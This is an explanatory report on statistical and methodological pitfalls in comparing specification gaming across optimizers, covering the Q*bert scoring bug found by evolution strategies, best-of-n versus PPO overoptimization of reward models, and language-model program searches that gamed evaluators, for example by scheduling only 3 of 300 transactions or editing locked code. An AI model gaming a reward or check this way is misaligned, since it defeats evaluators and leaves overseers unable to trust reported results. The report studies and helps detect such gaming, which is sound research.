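# Methodological pitfalls in comparing specification gaming across optimizers

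## What it means to compare optimizers on the same loophole

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on an objective as written without achieving what the objective's designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the block is fairly difficult, but flipping it over also raises the bottom face, and the arm learned to flip it.

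The height of that bottom face is a proxy reward, the score that training actually optimizes. The intended objective is a stack of two blocks. The flip is an exploit, one way of gaming one particular specification. An optimizer is the whole procedure that searches for high-scoring behaviour, including its exploration noise and stopping rule. Researchers sometimes run two optimizers in the same environment and check whether both arrive at the same exploit, usually to learn whether the exploit is due to the environment or the optimizer.

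An arm that waved about and never touched the red block would also leave the designers without a stack, but that is ordinary failure to learn. Such an arm scores badly on both the proxy reward and the intended objective, whereas one that games the reward scores well only on the proxy. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, similarly distinguishes reward hacking, which comes from a wrongly specified reward, from the difficulty of optimizing a correct reward when the search gets stuck at a local optimum. Researchers need both scores to tell these cases apart, because a rising training curve looks the same for a gamed task as for a solved one, and someone who watches only the behaviour may mistake a gamed task for an unlearned one.

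Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking", but that phrase has a second meaning. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a misspecified training reward from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task described in its prompt, whether or not training ever rewarded the cheating. Comparisons of optimizers concern the exploitation of a score under optimization pressure. The two meanings overlap when a language model writes the candidates in a search, because the model reads a description of the task while the search selects candidates by their score.

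### Where each optimizer puts its randomness

An optimizer has to try things it has not tried before, so it needs a source of random variation.

An evolution strategy (ES) puts the noise in the parameters. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) describe in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, each iteration makes *n* copies of a network's weights θ, adds Gaussian noise ε of scale σ to each copy, runs each one for an episode to get a return *F*, and then moves the weights towards the noise that did well:

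$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \, \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \, \varepsilon_i$$

where α is the learning rate. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per iteration. Each copy always wrote the token it rated most probable, so all of the exploration came from the parameters.

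Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a policy according to the rewards its sampled actions receive. In the common algorithms PPO and GRPO, the noise is in those actions. PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), makes actions that did better than expected more probable, but removes the incentive to move any action's probability by more than a set fraction (20% in the paper's best setting) in one round of updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and computes its baseline from the group's scores, so it needs no separate "critic" network (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

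Best-of-*n* sampling does not change the model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, draw *n* answers from the model, score each with the proxy reward and keep the highest-scoring one, so all the randomness comes from sampling.

In the newest family of optimizers, a language model proposes the variants. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs. The model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs in a population, an evaluator runs and scores the results, and the next round builds on the high scorers. Here too the randomness comes from sampling, but the samples are edited code and each round depends on the last. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a similar loop for written strategies, in which the model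 merges two strategies and then mutates the result.

Where an optimizer adds noise changes the objective it maximizes. Salimans and colleagues describe policy-gradient RL as maximizing the average return over random actions, and ES as maximizing the average return over random perturbations of the weights, which is a smoothed version of the original objective. They regard the two objectives as quite similar, but the difference could still matter for exploits. An exploit that works only at a very precise setting of the weights would probably lose most of its score when ES averages over perturbations. An exploit that needs a long run of individually unlikely actions would probably turn up rarely when the algorithm samples each action separately.

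### Four outcomes and how people read them

For two optimizers, A and B, and one exploit in one environment, either both optimizers use the exploit, only A does, only B does, or neither does.

When two optimizers exploit the same loophole, researchers usually infer that the environment has a flaw that any competent search would find. Gao and colleagues, who ran PPO and best-of-*n* against the same flawed reward models, reasoned similarly before looking at their results. They expected similarities between the two methods to reveal something general about over-optimization, and differences to suggest ways to improve the algorithms. The inference is weakened by the fact that two optimizers nearly always share more than an environment. In that experiment, PPO and best-of-*n* also shared a starting model.

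When different search strategies use the same model to write candidate programs, that model is a plausible common cause of a shared exploit, and it belongs neither to the environment nor to the search strategy. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on each of five tasks, with forty random seeds per strategy. One task asks for a schedule of 300 transactions, and its scorer accepted a program that placed only 3 of them. With GPT-5 mini writing the programs, 3 of 120 runs ended with such a program as their best. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same audit found none in 118 runs. Three cases are too few to prove that the model caused the difference.

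When only A uses the exploit, people tend to credit or blame A. Salimans and colleagues report that ES taught a simulated humanoid to walk sideways and backwards, gaits they never saw with TRPO, an RL algorithm that preceded PPO, and they take this as a sign of qualitatively different exploration. Qiu and colleagues report that RL tends to hack the reward when no other penalty restrains it, while ES does not. They attribute this to ES optimizing a distribution of solutions, which they argue is harder to hack than a single one. Both explanations may be right, but an "only A" or "only B" result can also arise because one optimizer had a larger budget or more careful tuning, or by luck. In the transaction task, all three exploiting runs belonged to OpenEvolve or AdaEvolve and none to EvoX. This is weak evidence that EvoX resists the exploit, because three exploiting runs placed at random among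 the 120 would all fall outside EvoX's forty about 29% of the time.

The "neither" outcome does not establish that the environment is sound. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm might find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so two weak optimizers can both miss a real hole. A null result is more trustworthy when there is independent evidence that the hole is closed. Oved and colleagues had such evidence for two tasks, packing circles in a square and the Heilbronn triangle problem, because the evaluators themselves check that a program's output is valid. None of the 120 runs on either task ended in a degenerate program.

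If exploits belong to the environment, engineers can look for them with an optimizer that needs little compute before running one that needs more. For example, an engineer could draw a few thousand samples from a fixed model, patch the holes they reveal, and only then begin RL training. The many stories of gaming from evolutionary robotics would also serve as warnings to people who train language models. Krakovna and colleagues lean toward this reading when they attribute gaming to the misspecified task and not to a flaw in the RL algorithm, though they concede in their remark about stronger algorithms that which exploits are found depends on the optimizer.

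AlphaEvolve offers some evidence on how far knowledge of past exploits helps in new runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls reward hacking common in many RL and evolutionary systems, and reports that AlphaEvolve's developers collected familiar patterns of hacking in a prompt for a "critique agent" that reviews each experiment before the search starts. The agent caught common hacks, but others still appeared during the runs. One user described a program that created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a robot controller seems unlikely to produce that exploit. According to Lehman, nobody has established whether evolutionary methods raise different safety problems from mainstream machine learning, so it is unclear whether safety research designed for one applies to the other.

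### From a loophole to a published exploit

What readers of this literature see is reports of exploits, and a report depends on a chain of events. The behaviour must be reachable through the interface that the optimizer controls. The search must find it within its budget. Model selection must keep it. Someone must notice it, and someone must publish it. The probability that an exploit from a given training run reaches a reader is then

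$$P(\text{reported}) = P(\text{reachable}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{reachable}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{kept}) \times P(\text{published} \mid \text{noticed})$$

The decomposition is original to this report. It applies the chain rule of probability to events that each require the ones before them, so it does not assume that the factors are independent. For one fixed interface, P(reachable) is either 0 or 1.

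Every optimizer in the comparison must be able to reach the loophole. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that language-model searches hack the reward significantly more often, and more subtly, when the model may rewrite a whole file than when it may only make scoped edits. In Cloudcast, a task about broadcasting data cheaply, the model was supposed to improve only one path-finding function, but full rewrites let it leave out some of the data, which cut the cost by an illegitimate 90%. Restrictions on edits must also be enforced. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search in which markers showed which code could be edited. The search engine did not enforce the markers when it applied edits, and one of the resulting hacks changed the locked code.

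An optimizer can fail to find a reachable exploit because its noise rarely produces the right behaviour. When Salimans and colleagues applied evolution strategies to standard network designs for Atari games, the perturbed networks in some games tended to take one action forever, whatever was on the screen. Changing the network's normalization fixed this. Before that change, evolution strategies would almost never have found an exploit in those games that needed two different actions, and an observer could easily have mistaken this for a fundamental property of the method.

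Optimizers differ in how readily they retain an exploit found by chance. Best-of-*n* keeps a single exploiting sample if it has the top score. PPO's clipping limits how much one round of updates can gain from the exploit, so the policy generally has to find it repeatedly. The ES of Salimans and colleagues replaces returns with ranks, which stops one extreme score from dominating an update. In program search, by contrast, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that one hacked solution with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. Something like this happened in the worst transaction-scheduling run of Oved and colleagues, where the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit.

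Researchers then select again when they decide which runs count, and this can reverse the apparent importance of two exploits. On PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, Oved and colleagues found degenerate best programs in 22 of 120 runs, but a validity check removed them before they affected any result. The transaction exploit produced the best program in only 3 of 120 runs, but no check removed it until the audit. Because the comparison takes the best program over many runs, the exploit gave AdaEvolve an apparent fivefold advantage over independent sampling, which fell to 2% after the audit.

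Some exploits are harder to notice than others. The PRISM failures were visible in the logs, but Oved and colleagues had to rerun the programs to catch the incomplete transaction schedules. Rerunning did not catch one Cloudcast exploit, in which programs misstated the network's prices, because the second run reproduced the false price. Only a comparison with the true network exposed it. Exploits can also be caught during the search. Ishibashi and colleagues have a second agent inspect each candidate that passes evaluation, and they bar suspected hacks from becoming parents. A search with this inspector is a different optimizer from one without it, even if everything else matches.

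**Published.** Researchers often patch a hacked reward and report only the polished experiment, as Lehman observes.

A claim about two optimizers is mainly a claim about what they find, and partly about what they keep. Reports can mislead about both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B each have a 40% chance of finding a reachable exploit in a training run, and that selection keeps it in 75% of those runs. The team running A inspects the behaviour of every final policy and notices 90% of the exploits that survive. The team running B looks mostly at scores and notices 20%. Each team publishes two thirds of what it notices. Over 100 runs each, the expected counts are:

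| Stage | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds the exploit | 40 | 40 |
| Selection keeps it | 30 | 30 |
| Team notices it | 27 | 6 |
| Team publishes it | 18 | 4 |

The reported rates are 18% and 4%, so a reader would conclude that A is 4.5 times as prone to the exploit as B, but the whole gap comes from differences in how the runs were inspected. Even if B found the exploit in 90 of 100 runs, its team would publish only 9 cases, and A's reported rate would still be twice B's.

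## The Q*bert bug: three training runs per algorithm

Q\*bert is an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour and dodging enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained two evolution strategies on the game, and one found a bug worth nearly a million points. The BBC reported the discovery in *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, which contrasted evolutionary methods with deep reinforcement learning.

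Readers could see an "only A" outcome both between the two evolution strategies, because only one found the bug, and between evolution and RL, because evolution seemed to have found something RL had missed. Neither conclusion has much support, mainly because each algorithm had only three training runs.

### Two evolution strategies on eight games

Salimans and colleagues had shown that their ES could compete with RL on Atari. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to know whether this depended on that particular algorithm, which they call OpenAI ES, so they compared it with a much simpler "canonical" ES from the 1970s. Like OpenAI ES, the canonical ES tries λ noisy copies of the weights θ in each iteration, but it throws away all but the μ best. It then moves the weights towards a weighted mean of the noise in the survivors:

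$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{\mu} w_j \, \varepsilon_j, \qquad w_j \propto \log(\mu + 0.5) - \log(j)$$

where *j* = 1 is the best scorer and σ is the size of the noise. In the main experiment λ was 798 and μ was 50, which gives the best copy about 8% of the total weight. OpenAI ES uses all 798 copies, weighted by rank, and the best copy's share is well under 1%. A single copy that stumbles on an exploit therefore has more influence on the next step in the canonical ES. This is a plausible reason for the two algorithms to differ, and a good experiment could test it.

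Nobody had released code for OpenAI ES on Atari, so Chrabaszcz and colleagues reimplemented it with Salimans's help. They trained each algorithm three times on each of eight games, using 400 CPUs for 10 hours per run. They labeled these results "5 hours" because 800 CPUs would take about half the time. They also saved the policy after two hours or one billion frames, whichever came first, and labeled it "1 hour". They played 30 evaluation episodes with each policy, starting each episode with up to 30 random "no-op" actions.

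These are the Q\*bert scores, as means and standard deviations over the 30 episodes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues sorted the runs by score separately in each column, so the best run at one hour is not necessarily the best at five.

| Training time | Run | OpenAI ES | Canonical ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Best | 8,275 ± 0 | 8,000 ± 0 |
| 1 hour | Middle | 1,400 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 |
| 1 hour | Worst | 1,250 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 |
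| 5 hours | Best | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| 5 hours | Middle | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| 5 hours | Worst | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

Salimans and colleagues reported a Q\*bert score of 147.5 for OpenAI ES after one hour. The three one-hour runs of the rewritten version scored 8 to 56 times as much. Some of that gap may come from differences in the code, but the highest of the three scores is also more than six times the lowest.

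### Baiting an enemy, and the scoring bug

Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe two exploits that the canonical ES found in Q\*bert. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life but gets enough points for the kill to earn an extra life, so it keeps repeating the cycle.

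Baiting does not depend on a malfunction in the game. It counts as specification gaming only if the intended objective was to progress through the levels and the score was a proxy for that, rather than the objective itself.

The other exploit does involve a malfunction. The agent completes the first level and then hops around, apparently at random. For reasons unknown to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the game does not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly a million before the episode's time limit.

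Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" but that he doubted the arcade version would show it. In a forum thread that LS650 (2018) started, one Atari player suspected a faulty emulator, while another remembered seeing the same thing once on a real console. In 2020 a third user, ChildOfCv, proposed a cause but had not tested it. If the level ends with the player in the bottom row and an enemy called Coily just above, a known movement glitch might carry Coily into a row that does not exist. The game would then keep writing his horizontal position over the timer that ends the level, because the two are adjacent in memory. If the theory is right, the bug occurs only when the player and Coily are in particular positions as the level ends, so few training runs would probably come across it.

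Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which run found the bug, but it was almost certainly the best five-hour canonical run. They report that the policy failed to trigger the bug in 22 of its 30 evaluation episodes. Eight episodes at about 980,000 points and 22 at about 2,600 would give a mean and standard deviation very close to that run's.

### What one run in three can show

The run-level exploit rate is the share of independent training runs that end in a policy using the exploit. After five hours, one of the three canonical ES runs used the scoring bug, and none of the three OpenAI ES runs did. Judging by the scores, neither algorithm had found the bug after one hour, so an experimenter who stopped then would have reported that neither exploits it.

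Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both algorithms are equally prone to the exploit. Only one of the six runs used the exploit, and the split would be equally uneven whichever algorithm that run belonged to, so the two-sided *p*-value is 1. With three runs per algorithm, no result could have reached the usual 5% threshold. Even if all three runs of one algorithm had used the exploit and none of the other's had, *p* would have been 0.10.

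The zero for OpenAI ES also rules out very little. If each run has probability *p* of ending in the exploit, then *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For three runs, the bound is 63%. If OpenAI ES exploited the bug in half of its training runs, one in eight three-run experiments would still show no cases. The canonical ES's rate is just as uncertain, since one run out of three gives an exact 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%.

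Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of runs needed to see an exploit at least once with 95% probability:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

An exploit that appears in 10% of training runs needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of being seen at least once. Three runs would catch it only 27% of the time. If both algorithms had this 10% rate, about 40% of experiments with three runs per algorithm would show the exploit in only one of them, which would look like a difference between optimizers. If the true rates were one third and zero, an experimenter would need about 19 runs per algorithm for an 80% chance of a significant result.

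The canonical ES also had more training runs on Q\*bert, 18 against three for OpenAI ES. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained it three times with each of six values of μ, from 10 to 400, before fixing μ at 50 for the analysis. If each run had a 10% chance of producing an exploit, 18 runs would produce at least one 85% of the time. The score table covers only the runs with μ = 50, but a researcher looking for interesting behaviour to describe could draw on all 18.

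Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to show that a basic ES is competitive, not to compare how often the two algorithms exploit bugs. They stress that individual runs vary a great deal, and using three runs was not unusual at the time. It is a mistake, though, to treat the Q\*bert anecdote as a measured difference between the algorithms.

### Thirty episodes of one policy

The episode-level exploit rate is the share of evaluation episodes in which one trained policy uses the exploit. Each policy was evaluated over 30 episodes, and the one that found the scoring bug used it in 8 of them, or 27%. More episodes would estimate that policy's rate more precisely, but they would not help predict whether the next training run will find the bug.

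Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the episodes to test whether the algorithms differed. They paired the runs by rank (best with best, and so on) and applied a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by their order, to the 30 scores of each policy. After five hours, the canonical ES did significantly better in 9 of the 24 pairs and significantly worse in 7. These tests can show that two particular policies differ, but testing whether the algorithms differ requires treating each training run as a single observation, which leaves three per algorithm for each game.

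On Q\*bert, the best OpenAI policy at one hour scored 8,275 in all 30 of its episodes, and the best canonical policy scored 8,000 in all 30 of its own. A rank test on the two sets of scores would give overwhelming evidence of a difference, even though each set is just one number repeated 30 times.

At five hours, which algorithm ranks higher probably depends on the summary statistic. The best canonical policy's mean score is 20 times that of the best OpenAI policy. But in a typical episode, the canonical policy misses the bug and scores a few thousand points, while the OpenAI policy scores 12,775 every time.

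Because of the low episode-level rate, someone who watched one episode of the exploiting policy would miss the bug 73% of the time, and would need ten independent episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it. The canonical ES scores each noisy copy on a single episode, so if copies trigger the bug about as unreliably as the final policy did, the search also discards most of the copies that can trigger it. Playing several episodes per copy would identify these copies more reliably, but the search could then try fewer copies on the same budget.

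### Settings that open or close an exploit

Both evolution strategies played under the same rules, so the rules do not bias the comparison between them. Some rules differ from common practice in RL, though, which matters when comparing the Q\*bert result with published RL scores.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip each reward to between −1 and 1, as many RL experiments on Atari do, and they think this drew their agents towards high-value behaviour, sometimes to the detriment of the main objective. Their best Space Invaders policy hit the bonus mother-ship every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then stood where new enemies appear, although it could not tell when the invincibility ran out. Clipping would remove much of the reason to bait enemies in Q\*bert, because a kill would earn no more than changing the colour of one cube. Its effect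 on the scoring bug is harder to predict because it depends on whether the points arrive in a few large rewards or many small ones.

RL researchers also often end a training episode when the agent loses a life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let play continue to allow strategies that span several lives. Baiting is such a strategy, and no optimizer could learn it from the reward if training episodes stopped at the first death, because the episode would end before the extra life was of any use. The rule might also affect the scoring bug. One of the forum users describes the agent in the published video as throwing away its lives and finishing the first level on the last one, but nobody has shown whether the lost lives help to trigger the bug.

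Some evidence from another game suggests that this rule matters more than the type of optimizer. *First return, then explore* (2020) presents Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising states and explores from them. In one version, a policy trained with RL returns to those states. In Montezuma's Revenge, where losing a life carried no penalty, this policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the treasure room at the end of a level with no lives left, and a bug in the emulated game then stopped it from advancing. The researchers responded by ending episodes at the first death, but only for this version of the method. Readers who compare the two versions for risky behaviour are therefore comparing two different environments.

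The score from an endless loop depends on the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues stopped every episode at 25,000 steps, by which point the bug yields "nearly a million points". Salimans and colleagues adjusted the limit during training, for instance to twice the average episode length, which would have cut such a loop short if most episodes were brief. Both algorithms rank their copies by score, so a shortened loop might still rank first, but by a smaller margin, and it might lose to a copy that plays well.

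A long limit can also make high scores misleading. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, the emulator sends a reward of minus one million when the score passes a million. One agent's Asterix scores climbed to a million and then collapsed to seemingly random values, even though it was playing almost perfectly. A weaker agent could therefore appear better, and an exploit that scored over a million could look like a failure to learn.

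Finally, play involved very little randomness. The policy always took its top-rated action, so episodes varied mainly because of the random no-ops at the start. In nine of the twelve Q\*bert results above, even these made no difference to the score. Many later Atari experiments use "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This would disrupt an exploit that requires an exact sequence of moves. The scoring bug already failed to appear in most episodes when only the opening varied, so sticky actions would probably make it rarer.

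### High Q\*bert scores from reinforcement learning

Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared the behaviour of their evolved policies with solutions that RL algorithms find, but they trained no RL agents. They concluded that evolution strategies have "very different performance characteristics", partly because they learn to exploit the environment in some games. The published scores cast doubt on this conclusion for Q\*bert.

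*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the anecdote collection that helped spread the story, puts the Q\*bert record before the bug at around 24,000 points. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) had already reported a score of 572,510 for one version of QR-DQN, an RL agent that learns to predict the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the average. That is more than twice the mean score of the ES policy that exploited the bug. Another version of QR-DQN, which differs only in how the loss function treats small errors, scored 26,646.

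*IMPALA* (2018) also reports widely different scores for variants of one RL algorithm. Its agent scored 351,200 on Q\*bert with a deep network, 18,901 with a shallow one, and 10,717 with a deep network trained on all the games at once. These gaps are as striking as the one between the two evolution strategies, and luck may have contributed to any of them.

A mean score cannot show whether these agents used the bug. An average of 572,510 could come from a policy that triggered the bug in a little over half of its episodes, or from one that played many levels well. If QR-DQN used the bug, RL found it before the ES did, and the exploit belongs in the "both" category. If not, the bug may still be an exploit that RL rarely finds.

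How researchers choose which policy to report complicates this further. The QR-DQN scores are the agent's best results from evaluations after every million frames of training, up to 200 million. An exploit that appeared at only one checkpoint could therefore still set the reported score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues evaluated the final policy of each run, so they would have missed an exploit that the agent learned and then lost during training.

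Recordings of the evaluation episodes would answer the question, and a program could check them automatically. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a program like this for a different bug. While exploring Montezuma's Revenge with a tree search, the researchers found that an agent carrying a key can jump from a rope towards a platform in one room and collect a reward on contact. The game takes the key, but another one eventually appears in the first room, so the agent can repeat this forever. The researchers' program compares part of the screen with stored images of the room. If the agent receives a reward while the visual signs of the exploit are present, the program flags the exploit and ends that branch of the search.

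With a similar check for blinking platforms and a level that never advances, researchers could count occurrences of the Q\*bert bug across hundreds of runs of any algorithm. The Montezuma bug is also a reason to be cautious about null results. Researchers had tested exploration on the game for years, but according to *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, nobody had documented this loop.

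### Seed variance in language-model training

Random seeds still matter a great deal when researchers train language models with RL. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case, in which rewards are random and unrelated to whether answers are correct. They saved answers from two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of pre-training and one from early in the next training stage. They then trained the later checkpoint 16 times on each set of answers.

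The later checkpoint began with 13.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems. After training on the earlier checkpoint's answers, it reached 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points. The best run accounts for nearly all of that average, as the other 15 had a mean gain of about 0.4 points. A researcher who picked three of the 16 runs at random would have an 81% chance of missing the best one.

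When the same checkpoint trained on its own answers, the best run reached only 57.0%, but the average gain was 13.7 points. So the earlier checkpoint's answers look better if we compare best runs, but worse if we compare averages. Relying on anecdotes about exploits amounts to comparing best runs, since one striking run is enough for an anecdote.

Random rewards probably exaggerate the variance between runs, because they don't guide the runs towards the same solution. Training with informative rewards should vary less overall. The search for a rare exploit may still resemble the random case at first, since the reward gives little guidance towards the exploit until a sample reaches it.

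Another experiment by Mao and colleagues shows how much more informative a null result is with enough runs. They replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and did 32 training runs in each of two conditions, starting from a checkpoint with 20.5% accuracy. The best run reached 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run exceeded 23% when they removed it. Zero large jumps in 32 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 9% on the rate of such jumps, compared with 63% for the three Q\*bert runs of OpenAI ES.

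## Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning: which budget to match

Extra training runs make an estimated exploit rate more precise, but the rate itself depends on how long each run lasts. An optimizer that searches for longer has more chances to find a loophole, so a fair comparison gives both the same budget. But optimizers that use the same amount of one resource can use very different amounts of another.

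Gao and colleagues encountered this problem in 2022, in what is still the best-known comparison of two optimizers on one flawed reward. Best-of-*n* sampling over-exploited the reward much sooner than PPO on one measure of how hard each method had optimized, but the two looked much alike on another.

### A reward model in place of human judges

A reward model is a neural network that scores an answer by predicting how much people would like it. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then optimize a language model against its scores. Measuring how far this optimization has gone wrong requires many more human judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by treating the scores of one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They called this the "gold" model.

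The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the labels for validation and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The optimizers used only a proxy's scores, but the researchers could check the gold score at any point.

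Most of the experiments used a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters as the starting policy. For best-of-*n*, Gao and colleagues chose the shape of their curve from data up to *n* = 1,000 and tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000. For RL, they ran PPO with mostly default settings, and they acknowledge that other settings might produce different trends.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48 and a proxy score of 0.23. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34 and a proxy score of 0.90. The best of 30,000, about potholes, had a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic, but the gold score averaged over many questions rises with *n* and then falls.

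A gap between proxy and gold scores is not enough to show that an optimizer has found a loophole. Suppose the proxy is simply the gold score *X* plus independent, normally distributed noise *Z*. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy reward brings only

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

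points of gold reward on average. But the gold score still goes up, so noise of this kind cannot explain why it eventually fell. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A falling gold score is therefore better evidence of gaming than a gap.

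### KL divergence and the two fitted curves

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a trained model's output distribution π has moved from that of the starting model π₀:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers *y* sampled from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio between *y*'s probability under the new model and its probability under the original model. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if the two models are identical.

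Best-of-*n* leaves the model's weights alone, but it does change the distribution of answers. Let *u* be the fraction of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single sample, every value of *u* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of *n* samples, the density at *u* is *n*uⁿ⁻¹, so the log-ratio in the definition is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*. The average of log *u* over winning answers is −1/*n*, which gives

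$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling from the initial policy is usually computed as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is about 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000 and only about 10 nats for *n* = 60,000. RL has no such formula, and Gao and colleagues found that its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

They then fitted the gold reward *R* as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence:

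$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

In both curves, α determines the early gain and β the later decline. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and the RL curve at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). The RL form fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives tested.

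The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and optimizing against larger proxies did less damage. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same KL at peak gold score and almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This supports the idea that the flaw is in the reward model, although the researchers tried only two policy sizes. They also thought these models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

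### Why equal KL is not equal optimization

PPO used far more KL than best-of-*n* to reach the same improvement or the same degree of overoptimization, so at equal KL, best-of-*n* appears to exploit the reward model more aggressively. Gao and colleagues advise against this comparison. KL gives clean trends within one method, but methods differ greatly in how much KL they use for the same amount of optimization.

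Best-of-*n* only chooses among answers sampled from the starting model, so it stays close to that model. In RL, each update changes the policy that the previous update produced, and some of the changes may be unrelated to the reward. A policy that drifted from British to American spelling would increase its KL without necessarily affecting either score. But a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

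Best-of-*n* also has a theoretical advantage when methods are matched by KL. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that earlier work had shown it achieves a nearly optimal win rate for a given KL. Matching by KL therefore compares PPO with a method that is close to the best possible at raising the proxy score within that limit, so we should expect best-of-*n* to over-optimize sooner as well.

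Gao and colleagues also compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the quantity both optimize, and found them much more alike. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, so it initially exploited the proxy more. Later, its gold score reached a higher peak than that of best-of-*n*.

A KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the starting model, does not solve the problem. In these experiments it gave PPO a higher proxy score at a given KL but no measurable gain in gold score, so the gap between the two scores widened. Its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping training early. Comparisons of ES and GRPO that report KL need the same caution, because a smaller KL may reflect how a method moves through the space of policies rather than how much it has exploited the reward.

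### Corrections and additions since 2022

The best-of-*n* KL formula is exact only if no two answers tie, which is roughly true of long texts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula otherwise overstates the KL, by an amount that can grow without limit as *n* increases. Suppose the highest-scoring answer has a probability of 1% under the starting model. Even a method that always gives this answer has a KL of only log 100, or 4.6 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. The error matters for exploits that are short and common, such as an empty answer that a faulty scorer accepts.

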